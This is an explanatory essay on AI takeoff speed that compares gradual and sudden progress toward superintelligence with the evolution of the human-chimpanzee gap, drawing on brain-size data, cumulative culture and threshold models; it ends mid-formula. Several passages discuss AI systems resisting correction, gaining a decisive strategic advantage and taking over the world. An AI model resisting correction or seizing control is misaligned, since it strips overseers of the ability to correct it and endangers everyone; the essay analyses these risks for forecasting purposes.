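# Gradual AI Progress and the Gap Between Human-Level and Superhuman AI

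## What smooth progress, a sudden jump and a large gap each mean

Researchers who expect AI to overtake human thinking disagree about whether it will do so through many slightly better systems or in one large leap. Gradual progress tends to sound more reassuring, partly because people mistake a change made in small steps for a small change.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use an example from biology to counter this mistake in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They observe that the brains of humanity's ancestors grew and improved "one step at a time", yet a "giant qualitative gap" still opened between humans and chimpanzees. They think AI will probably follow the same pattern.

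A single example of gradual progress producing a large gap is enough to refute the argument that gradual progress must have modest results. Separate evidence is needed to show whether or when AI will open such a gap, and whether the gap would put AI in charge of anything.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Human-level AI is often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which writers define in different ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, across a wide range of fields. Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Today a developer who gets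 alignment wrong can usually notice, retrain the system and try again. There may be no second try with an AI strong enough to resist correction, so people who worry about alignment care a lot about the shape of takeoff. A long run of intermediate systems might give them practice before they face such an AI.

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether AI progress would be gradual or sudden on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, as Dai and Crowley recount in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* ("foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff). Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many people's inventions accumulating over decades. Yudkowsky expected a transition lasting between a few hours and a few years, according to the history in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher,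 defended the gradualist side in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) then debated at length in an online chat. They settled little, and took months to find one forecast they disagreed on clearly enough to bet on, about when AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad. The 2025 book revived the debate. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, argued that even fast progress gives humanity more than one attempt if it is continuous, and that the book's argument requires a radical discontinuity which its authors never defend. They reply that the speed of takeoff does not change the outcome. Collier later admitted in a comment thread that she had drafted finer distinctions between an intelligence explosion, a fast takeoff and a discontinuity, but had published the most extreme version, which was not accurate.

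### Four properties that can come apart

It is an easy mistake to make, since at least four properties hide behind words like "gradual" and "sudden".

Progress is smooth, or continuous, when no single step is large compared with the steps before it. The opposite is a discontinuity, a single step worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. Speed is how much calendar time the whole change takes. CeSIA's AI safety textbook distinguishes continuity from speed by describing continuity as a measure of surprise. The gap at the end is qualitative when one side can do whole kinds of things that the other cannot do at all, and decisive when the stronger side reliably wins a conflict with the weaker.

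Yudkowsky and Soares describe human evolution as a smooth process that took millions of years and produced a qualitative and decisive gap between humans and chimpanzees, which now live where humans let them.

Smooth progress can also be very fast. In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, built an economic model of AI takeoff with no sudden leaps. His central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and would become significantly superhuman within another year. Scott Alexander, summarising the model on Astral Codex Ten, compared it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Davidson dislikes the phrase "slow takeoff" for this reason.

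The phrase "slow takeoff" is also confusing because a slow takeoff can mean that AI matters sooner. Christiano argued this in 2018. If early AI already speeds up research a little, then at any date before superintelligence arrives, AI is further along in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. In an exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous because it lines up the two curves at the arrival of superintelligence, as if that date were fixed. He said that people who believe in slow takeoff usually expect the large effects later, measured from the present. Both descriptions are fair if it is clear whether time is measured from the present or back from superintelligence.

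A discontinuity can be large when measured in years of earlier progress, even if the gap between the new record and the old one is small. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed the history of technology in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). It put the Eiffel Tower, for example, about 10,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in record building heights. But the tower was less than twice as tall as the Washington Monument, the previous record holder. The lead in years was so large because builders had added so little height since the pyramids.

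Nuclear weapons combined a sudden jump with a huge gap. AI Impacts finds that energy released per weight of explosive jumped by about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. It finds no clear progress in energy per dollar, though the evidence is weak, so a claim that progress was sudden needs to name the measure. The gap was arguably decisive against Japan in 1945, but it did not let the United States dictate to the Soviet Union in the four years before the Soviets tested their own bomb.

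So a large gap need not be decisive, and chess programs are a milder example of this. Their ratings rose from 1984 to 2018 without any jump worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, by AI Impacts' count. By the end, no human champion had a realistic chance against them, but they had no power over anything except chess. Collier expects a wide range of AI ability in which systems beat human experts but could not take over the world. Whether an AI could take over depends on how people and other AIs respond, and on obstacles that intelligence may not remove, such as laboratory experiments that take months to run.

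These properties are logically separate, but one may still help cause another. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* suggests that a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority for one actor to take control of the world if it chose, arguably requires a large discontinuity somewhere, because otherwise rivals would have something nearly as good. That is a claim about competition between developers, and it could be wrong even if progress is perfectly smooth. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, similarly separates each of the usual claims about superintelligence into a view about direction and a view about speed and scale, so a reader can accept the direction and doubt the rest.

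### Two ways of measuring, and what they leave out

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity in years. It extends the earlier trend from the last data point, calculates how long that trend would have taken to reach the new value, and subtracts the time that actually passed. In the group's example, a quantity that had been growing by two units a year stood at 600 units five years ago, and a new invention has now raised it to 800. The 200-unit increase would have taken 100 years on the earlier trend but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. It examined 38 trends, chosen because they looked likely to contain jumps, and found ten events that clearly put a trend more than 100 years ahead.

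If the quantity had been growing by 40 units a year instead of two, the same rise from 600 to 800 in five years would be five years of progress at the earlier pace, and the discontinuity would be zero. The measure compares a step with the pace before it, so it doesn't measure how far apart the two ends are or what the difference lets anyone do.

The size of a jump also depends heavily on which trend it is measured against. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been growing hyperbolically, with the growth rate itself rising.

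AI Impacts also leaves out two kinds of event that many people would call sudden. The first is the arrival of something entirely new, when a quantity goes from zero to a positive number. The group treats these cases separately because its method would count them all as infinitely large, and it doubts that they matter much unless some broader measure also jumps. Yudkowsky's favourite examples are often of this kind. He pointed out to Christiano that the Wright brothers built prototypes, but not prototypes that flew 80 percent slower. Some of the disagreement about how often technology jumps may be about whether to count such firsts. The second is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an increasing rate. AI Impacts notes that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little quicker than the last, though people living through it might find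 it hard to see the difference.

Christiano defines takeoff speed by the growth of the world economy. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year. World output now grows at just under 3 percent a year and takes roughly 25 years to double. So a "slow" takeoff could quadruple the world economy in five years, which would take about half a century at the present rate.

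This test of acceleration checks whether the economy grows at an intermediate rate before it reaches an extreme one. The result is known once output first doubles within a year, so it doesn't depend on whether AI levels off shortly afterwards, a little above the best human experts, or keeps improving until no human could follow what it was doing.

Economic output is also only an indirect sign of AI's ability. Yudkowsky told Christiano that he expected growth to stay near 5 percent a year until the world abruptly ended, partly because regulation keeps new inventions out of use long after they work. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano replied that he would happily forecast gradual change on any other measure Yudkowsky named. That seems a fair challenge, but it doesn't make output a better measure of what AI can do.

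Older definitions classify takeoffs by calendar time. According to AI Impacts' summary of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Davidson's three or four years would be moderate on this scale. Cotra (2026) notes in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that the classic definition measures the time from AGI to superintelligence, but that it is hard to say how "super" superintelligence has to be without naming feats it should be able to perform.

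Forecasts have changed since the 2018 essay. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Christiano was predicting very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and was calling for a pause. A takeover that soon would leave no time for the four-year doubling that Christiano defines as slow.

### The same gap by two routes

Suppose some measure of AI ability has doubled every seven months for years and continues to do so. After 70 months it has doubled ten times, so it is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times higher than at the start. No month stands out, because growth is steady at about 10 percent a month, or a little more than threefold a year.

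A second measure could have the same history, except that the next system its developers finish is 1,024 times better than the one before. The gap between old and new would be exactly as large as in the first case, but it would appear in a single step instead of over almost six years.

Someone watching the steady climb can test systems at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512. This is a real advantage, but a limited one, because half of the total rise comes in the last seven months. At month 35, halfway through, the measure stands at 32, about 3 percent of its final value. If some important task needs a level of 600, the observer watches AI fail at it for more than five years and then succeed, with nothing unusual in the curve at that point. Alexander gives a version of this on Astral Codex Ten with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year and which researchers can measure only vaguely.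 The rise from 5 to 15 in one year leads to a paper in a third-tier journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 in a later year changes all of society.

Someone watching the single step would have no warning of it. Yet AI Impacts would not count it as even a moderate discontinuity, because it equals 70 months, or about 5.8 years, of progress at the earlier rate, and the threshold is ten years. If the measure had been doubling every 25 years, as world output does, the same step would equal 250 years of progress and count as a large discontinuity. The faster a field is already moving, the larger a jump must be to count as a discontinuity on this scale, which makes the scale awkward to use for AI.

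In either case, an observer can't tell from the curve how far it will rise or what a thousandfold rise will make possible. A lamp made 1,024 times brighter, for example, still only gives light. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that takeoff had already begun and felt less strange than one might expect. He also wrote that nobody yet knows how far past human-level intelligence AI can go.

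## How humans came to differ so much from other apes

The example of humans and chimpanzees rests on two claims: that the brains of human ancestors changed in small steps, and that those steps led to a difference in kind. Researchers can use fossil skulls to test the first claim, at least for brain size. The second is harder to test, partly because an individual human and an individual chimpanzee differ much less than their societies do.

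### A scaled-up primate brain

Brain volume averages about 405 millilitres in chimpanzees and about 1,330 in living humans, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023). The human brain is therefore a little over three times as large.

Brain volume is a poor guide to the number of neurons when two animals are only distantly related. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by breaking brain tissue down into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in it. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, reports that a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times larger, because its neurons are also bigger, whereas a primate brain with ten times as many is only about 11 times larger. By these rules, a rodent brain as heavy as a human one, 1.5 kilograms, would have some 12 billion neurons, and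 a typical primate brain of that weight would have 93 billion. The human brain has about 86 billion, so Herculano-Houzel calls it a scaled-up primate brain.

The human brain's neurons are also distributed among its regions in the usual proportions. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception, language and planning, makes up 82 percent of the human brain's mass but holds only 19 percent of its neurons, much the same share as in other mammals. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that humans have a more developed prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead. But Gabi, Neves and colleagues (2016), in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons*, found that this region holds about 8 percent of cortical neurons in humans and other primates alike. These counts don't measure how neurons are wired, which may still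 differ in humans.

Humans and chimpanzees differ less in their number of cortical neurons than their brain sizes suggest. Humans have about 16 billion. Collins, Turner and colleagues (2016), in *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere*, estimated that one half of a chimpanzee's neocortex has 3.7 billion neurons. The neocortex makes up nearly all of the cortex, so if the other half is similar, the chimpanzee has about 7.4 billion cortical neurons and the human a little more than twice as many.

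That ratio is rough. Collins and colleagues examined a single chimpanzee, and the three human studies compared in the review *The uniqueness of the human brain* found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 2.8. Researchers also still disagree about how many neurons the whole human brain has. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, asked whether anyone knows the number, and Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the figure against criticism of its sample size and method.

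A twofold or threefold difference seems a small cause for such a large effect. Herculano-Houzel points out that gorillas probably have about three times as many neurons as baboons, and humans about three times as many as gorillas. Yet the gap in ability is much larger between humans and gorillas than between gorillas and baboons. She suggests that because neurons work in combination, ability may rise exponentially with their number and may even cross a threshold. If so, tripling the neurons in a large brain would add more ability than tripling them in a small one. She offers no measurements to support this conjecture.

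In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel predicted that humans would have more neurons than any other animal. A year later, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) refuted this in *The elephant brain in numbers*, which counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human total. But 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, leaving only about 6 billion in the rest of the brain. So the number of neurons can explain why people outthink elephants only if the neurons that matter are mostly in the cortex, which is plausible but a narrower claim than the original prediction.

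### Steady growth or bursts

Brains could have grown gradually within each ancestral species, or they could have stayed the same size for most of a species' existence and grown in short bursts, often as a new species split off. Biologists call the second pattern punctuated equilibrium.

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, tested these possibilities on 285 fossil skulls of hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. They split each skull's date into two parts, the average date for its species and the skull's distance from that average. This let them test separately whether brain size increased over time within species and whether later species had larger brains than earlier ones. Since the dates, species labels and family tree are all uncertain, they ran the analysis on 1,000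 versions of the data and 1,000 possible trees.

Brains grew within species. The number of times a lineage had split did not help predict its brain size, which is evidence against sudden growth when new species formed. Growth was also faster in later species than in earlier ones, and fastest in Neanderthals. Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019) had already found in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution* that brain size relative to body size rose at an accelerating rate. One weakness is that 184 of the 285 skulls had no estimate of body mass, so Püschel and colleagues had to fill in values from other specimens of the same species. A different method of filling in the missing values gave the same result.

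Other researchers see a less even pattern in much of the same evidence. In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, Gingerich (2022) arranged 233 skulls by age and found that brains stayed about the same size from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, stayed level again until 0.7 million years ago, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago. Tattersall and colleagues call the growth extremely episodic. They complain that their field has grouped too many different fossils into too few species, which makes a branching history look like a single smooth line. They also find that brains expanded separately in at least three lineages of the genus *Homo*.

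These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Gingerich's shorter period of growth lasted half a million years, or about 20,000 generations. His trend over the whole 3.2 million years averages about 0.001 percent per generation, or a hundredth of a millilitre for a one-litre brain. The typical change from one generation to the next was far larger, about 0.15 standard deviations, which is close to the median in field studies of living species. If every generation had changed by that much in the same direction, the entire increase would have taken fewer than 100 generations, but increases and decreases mostly cancelled out. Even the bursts of growth consisted of ordinary-sized changes between generations, so the growth was smooth in the sense that matters here.

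Small changes in gene regulation might produce a much larger brain without any new design, because the cells that give rise to neurons multiply by doubling early in development. Two extra rounds of division would quadruple their number. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* cites experiments on organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown in the laboratory, in which one phase of these cells' division lasted 17.5 hours in human tissue and 12.8 hours in chimpanzee tissue.

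However, skulls provide little evidence of how brains were wired. If a brain reorganised suddenly without changing size, volume measurements might not show it. The fossils therefore support gradual growth in brain size, but they do not establish whether thinking changed as gradually.

### Apes against toddlers

Living animals provide some of the missing evidence. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but had not started school. The tasks took each participant three to five hours over several days.

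Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward as its container moved, choosing the larger of two quantities, or using a stick to reach something. In the other six, which were social, participants had to copy a demonstrated solution, follow a person's gaze, or work out what someone had tried and failed to do. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have done better than the apes on both kinds of task.

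Children and chimpanzees both got about 68 percent of the physical trials right, and orangutans got about 59 percent. On the social trials, the children got about 74 percent right and the apes got between 33 and 36 percent. Within the physical trials, chimpanzees did better than the children at following a reward as its location changed, combining quantities, and using a stick. The children did better at three tasks that required judging cause and effect before acting.

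Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have a special set of early skills for learning from other people, and that children use these to acquire most of the other abilities that distinguish human adults from other apes. They call this the cultural intelligence hypothesis.

The comparison was not entirely fair to either side. The children were toddlers, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the results can't show that human adults are no better than chimpanzees with physical objects. Every participant also dealt with a human experimenter, which probably helped the children in tasks that involved reading gestures and intentions. The apes had grown up in close contact with people, which would have reduced the children's advantage but perhaps not removed it.

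Chimpanzees can also do well against human adults on memory tasks. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa flashed numerals on a screen for about a fifth of a second and then covered them. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu touched the covered positions in the right order more accurately than university students. Silberberg and Kearns (2009) showed that people could reach Ayumu's level with practice, so the result is better evidence that chimpanzees can match humans at this task than that they are naturally better at it.

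### A difference of degree or of kind

Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the difference in mind between humans and the higher animals "certainly is one of degree and not of kind". Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli disputed this in their 2008 paper *Darwin's mistake*.

They accept that many animals notice when two things look alike, or when one is larger than another, but argue that only humans reason about the roles that things play in a relation, regardless of what those things look like. A person can see that a key is to a lock as a password is to an account, though the two pairs look nothing alike. They think this ability underlies language, analogy and theories about hidden causes, and they found no convincing evidence for it in experiments on any other species.

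Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi defend a version of Darwin's position in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024). They argue that humans can hold and process more information than other primates, and that this capacity, rather than a new mental faculty, lets humans use the general learning abilities they share with other primates to achieve things those primates never do. An animal that can keep only two items in mind will never discover a rule that links four, even if it learns in the same way as an animal that can keep four in mind.

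Herrmann's toddlers are hard to explain on this view, because more capacity should help with physical problems too, and the children had no overall lead there. Cantlon and Piantadosi's supporters could reply that children of two and a half are too young for the advantage to show. That seems reasonable, since human adults can solve physical problems that chimpanzees can't. Penn and colleagues, who propose a new faculty, need to explain how it arose in a brain with the same kinds of parts in roughly the same proportions. New wiring could explain it, but the evidence on neuron numbers doesn't independently support that.

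Herculano-Houzel agrees with Darwin and thinks it increasingly likely that humans differ from other large-brained animals in how far their abilities extend and how they combine. Tattersall and colleagues propose a late break. They think modern thought began when people started to use symbols, probably after inventing language with brains that could already support it. One of their reasons is that human brains have since shrunk, which would be odd if modern thinking were simply the last stage of brain growth. The average was about 1,499 millilitres in people of the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 12,000 years ago, and is 11 percent lower today.

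The two camps disagree about what is inside a human mind. Neither denies that humans differ qualitatively from other apes, since no chimpanzee could write a proof or plan a journey to another planet. Their disagreement matters more for whether adding more of what human minds already have could open a similar gap above humans.

### Knowledge that nobody could invent alone

Chimpanzees and many other animals have culture, if the word means behaviour that members of a group learn from one another. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* describes cumulative culture, a more demanding kind, as a ratchet in which each generation builds on what earlier ones devised, until the group has skills that no individual could have invented alone.

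Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault tried to date the start of cumulative culture in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began during the Middle Pleistocene* (2024). They counted the distinct steps needed to make each type of stone tool. For comparison, tool use by other primates and toolmaking attempts by inexperienced people took one to six steps. Tools from before 1.8 million years ago took two to four steps, well within a beginner's ability. From then until about 600,000 years ago, they took four to seven. After that the number rose quickly, to as many as 18.

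The review *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) accepts the date of about 600,000 years ago for evidence that hominins had come to depend on cumulative culture. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives a wider range for the earliest evidence, between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. It cites hafting, joining a stone point to a wooden shaft, which takes several separately prepared parts and often an adhesive. Someone who only watched a finished spear being used would struggle to work out how to make one.

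The real date could be earlier, because stone outlasts most other materials and complicated methods for preparing plants or working wood might have left no trace. Still, the early record shows that knowledge can be passed on without growing. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no break in the early African record long enough to suggest that hominins ever lost the knowledge of how to make stone tools. They seem to have handed it down for more than a million years while adding very little.

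Two experiments published in 2024 complicated the claim that only humans can learn what they could not invent. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary a box that released peanuts. To get the peanuts, a chimpanzee had to pick up a wooden ball, hold open a drawer, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. After three months, none had succeeded. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and over the next two months 14 others learned the skill.

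Alice Bridges and colleagues obtained a similar result with insects in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*. Their bees had to push aside a blue tab before they could move a red tab and uncover a drop of sugar. Colonies left with this puzzle box for up to 24 days never opened it. The researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily rewarding the first step, but some untrained bees then learned both steps from a demonstrator without being rewarded for the first.

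In both cases, though, people invented the skill. The experiments show that chimpanzees and bumblebees can pass on a skill that is too hard for them to discover, but a wild population would first have to come up with one worth passing on.

Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argue in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024) that traditions build up in other species too but eventually stop developing, while human culture keeps producing new possibilities. They link this difference to people's ability to plan long sequences of actions with goals inside other goals. Their view fits the evidence better than the claim that only humans accumulate knowledge, but it is harder to prove because a culture that has not yet reached its limit looks the same as one without a limit.

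### One human without a society

Herrmann and colleagues expect that a healthy child who grew up with enough food and shelter but no language, tools or teaching "would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills". As an adult, that person might rediscover that a broken stone has a sharp edge, but would be much less likely to invent a hafted spear and could not make a metal one.

The gap between this person and a chimpanzee would be real but fairly modest. Almost everything that makes humans dominant, from farming to vaccines, is part of the gap between societies. One reason to separate the two gaps is that human societies kept gaining power after brains had stopped growing. Farming, writing, industry and space travel all came within the last 12,000 years or so, among people whose brains were on average slightly smaller than those of their Pleistocene ancestors.

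Older evidence also shows that brain size and technology need not change together. The first stone tools appeared without any clear increase in brain volume, as Tattersall and colleagues observe. The much later *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall, lived on an Indonesian island until some 50,000 years ago. It made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres, hardly larger than a chimpanzee's, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

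Culture can't be the whole explanation, though. The apes in Herrmann's study had grown up in human care, and they still scored about half as well as toddlers on social tasks. Chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn to talk. Individual humans differ from other apes largely in their ability to learn from others, and mathematical models of culture suggest that a modest advantage in that ability could matter enormously over thousands of generations.

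Culture also helped humans evolve the large brains they use to learn it. Herculano-Houzel estimates in *In the Light of Evolution* that a brain uses about 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons, so a human brain needs about 516. The 60 billion neurons that humans have gained since an ancestor with an orangutan-sized brain use about 360 kilocalories a day, which a great ape could probably not spare on its usual diet. Cooking may have supplied the energy for many of them, because cooked food yields more energy and takes less time to eat. Key describes a similar loop in which better tools improved the diet, the better diet supported larger brains, and larger brains allowed humans to make better tools. Although we can imagine a person without anything society taught them, individual and social abilities increased each other over evolutionary time.

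### Slow changes and fast ones

The following brain dates come mainly from Gingerich and Tattersall and colleagues, and the early tool dates mainly from Key. The time between milestones shrinks sharply. About 2.7 million years passed between the oldest known stone tools and tools too complex for one person to have invented, then nearly 600,000 years before farming, and then about 12,000 years before people walked on the Moon. Almost any history can seem to accelerate if its milestones are chosen in hindsight. But the final stage would stand out under most choices, because the way people live changed most during it, while average brain size did not increase.

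| When | What changed | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 4 million years ago | The earliest likely hominins had brains of about 300 to 370 millilitres, smaller than the average chimpanzee's today | Little growth in 3 million years |
| 3.3 million years ago | The oldest known stone tools appeared | Toolmaking stayed simple for the next 1.5 million years |
| 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago | Brains grew, and hand-axes appeared from about 1.76 million years ago | About 20,000 generations |
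| 1.5 to 0.7 million years ago | Brain size levelled off; hominins made bone tools and used fire by 780,000 years ago at the latest | About 32,000 generations with little brain growth |
| 700,000 to 10,000 years ago | Brains grew again; toolmaking became too complex for one inventor about 600,000 years ago, and wooden spears appeared by 400,000 | About 28,000 generations |
| The last 12,000 years | People developed farming, writing, industry and space travel, while average brain size fell slightly | Fewer than 500 generations |

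## How small changes in ability can produce large changes in results

Something must have turned the small changes in human ancestors' brains into large differences in what people could do. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect a threshold effect, in which a small change in some quantity has a large result because the quantity is near a critical value. This term labels the pattern more than it explains it. At least four processes can produce large results from small changes. Each takes a line or two of mathematics to describe, and they differ greatly in how much warning they give before the large change.

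### Chain reactions

In a nuclear chain reaction, a neutron splits a uranium atom, releasing more neutrons that may split other atoms. When a uranium-235 atom splits, it releases about 2.4 neutrons on average, but many of them escape or end up in atoms that don't split. The University of Idaho's *Neutron multiplication factor*, a textbook chapter, defines the multiplication factor, k, as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, sustains itself if k is exactly 1, and grows if k is above 1.

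Suppose k is 0.99. One neutron leads on average to 0.99 neutrons in the next generation, 0.98 in the one after that, and so on. The reaction dies out after an average total of 1/(1 − k), or 100 neutrons, including the first. If k is 1.01, the number of neutrons grows with each generation. Generation n has an average of kⁿ neutrons, so the thousandth has about 21,000 and the two-thousandth about 440 million.

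Yudkowsky and Soares use this example in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* because neutrons hit atoms in the same way whether the multiplication factor is just below 1 or just above it. Above 1, slightly more of them cause another split.

The number of neutrons starts to climb before k reaches 1. The US Department of Energy's *Effect of Reactivity Changes on Subcritical Multiplication*, a worked example for reactor operators, describes a reactor that multiplies the neutrons from its starting source by 2.5 when k is 0.6 and by 71.4 when k is 0.986. Crossing 1 determines whether the reaction grows, but not how fast. Growth is slow just above 1, and at 1.01 the number of neutrons takes about 70 generations to double. How many seconds that takes depends on the design. A bomb uses only the neutrons released at the moment of splitting, while a reactor also relies on some released later, which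 gives its operators time to react.

The formula fails when k changes along the way, as k usually does. It falls as a bomb blows itself apart, or as an epidemic, which follows the same mathematics, runs out of people to infect. The formula also gives only an average. When k is just above 1, most chains that start from a single neutron die out by chance, and a few very large ones account for most of the total. Anyone who applies the analogy to AI that improves AI therefore has to argue that k would exceed 1 and stay there long enough to matter.

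### Accurate copying

Knowledge can die away or grow in much the same way. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction f of what its parents knew and adds one new unit. The group's knowledge then levels off at 1/(1 − f) units, the same sum as for the dying chain reaction. A group that keeps 85 percent levels off at about 7 units, and one that keeps 99 percent levels off at 100 units.

Knowledge keeps growing only if people build on what they already have, so that a group that knows more also adds more. If each generation keeps 95 percent of its parents' knowledge and adds an amount equal to 4 percent of it, the total shrinks by 1 percent per generation. If each adds 6 percent instead, the total grows by 1 percent per generation, which puts culture above its equivalent of k = 1.

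*Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) simulates this kind of growth. An imaginary group starts with two of ten possible basic skills. At each step, the group either invents another basic skill, combines two skills into a new one, modifies a skill it has, or loses one, each with a fixed probability. The loss rate stands in for copying accuracy, because skills that people copy badly don't last long.

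After 5,000 steps, culture had built up only in groups where losses made up at most half of all events. It built up a little at a loss rate of 0.5 and far more at 0.4, and at lower rates accumulation was almost inevitable. The loss rate alone explained 75 percent of the variation in an overall measure of cumulative culture. The rate of combining skills explained 30 percent, and the rate of inventing basic skills had no detectable effect.

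The location of this threshold follows largely from how the model counts skills. Each event adds or removes one skill, so if r is the loss rate, the expected change per event is 1 − 2r. At 0.6, a group loses a fifth of a skill per event and soon has nothing left to build on. At 0.4, it gains a fifth of a skill per event, or about 1,000 over the whole run. The threshold therefore has to be near 0.5. Lewis and Laland checked that the effect of a low loss rate wasn't just the effect of a high rate of creativity. They varied the four rates independently, and loss still mattered most. They also pointed out that nobody had measured how accurately different species copy, so the model can't show which side of the threshold chimpanzees are on, or when human ancestors crossed it.

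*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) simulates brains evolving along with culture. Individuals can learn by themselves or from others. A larger brain can hold more knowledge but raises the risk of an early death, unless it holds enough useful knowledge to offset that risk. The simulation ran for 200,000 generations, about as many as have passed since the human lineage split from that of chimpanzees. Muthukrishna and colleagues counted culture as cumulative if an individual had less than a one in a thousand chance of working out the group's average knowledge alone.

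Culture became cumulative under a wide range of conditions when everyone began as a social learner and learners picked up more than about 85 percent of what the people they copied knew. If everyone instead began by learning alone, which Muthukrishna and colleagues consider more realistic, learners had to pick up close to 100 percent, because the first social learners tend to lose out when nobody knows anything worth copying.

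In this model, culture and brain size increase each other. The model suggests that this loop is so rare in nature because accurate copying is not enough to start it. Ancestors also had to be fairly good at solving problems alone, knowledge had to greatly improve survival in their environment, and the most knowledgeable individuals could not have too large a share of the offspring. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the simulation put social learners at a deliberate disadvantage. Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, found a similar runaway process with a separate model, so the loop doesn't seem to depend on one set of assumptions.

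The argument from copying accuracy fails if learners can repair a bad copy. For example, someone who hears a garbled version of a familiar kind of story may restore the ending that makes sense. Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021) argue in *Culture without copying or selection* that traditions can survive this way because people tend to change what they learn in the same direction. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* discusses experiments in which people improved a design over several "generations" without teaching, just by looking at earlier finished products. But accuracy still helps. According to the review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, laboratory groups are more likely to make cumulative improvements when they can use teaching or language. This is decent evidence that accurate copying matters, but much weaker evidence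 that one critical accuracy applies to every skill. For example, copying errors that would ruin a hafted spear can still leave a usable stone flake.

### Long chains of steps

Suppose an AI gets each step of a task right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps, H, at which the chance of success has fallen to some level s:

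H = ln s / ln p

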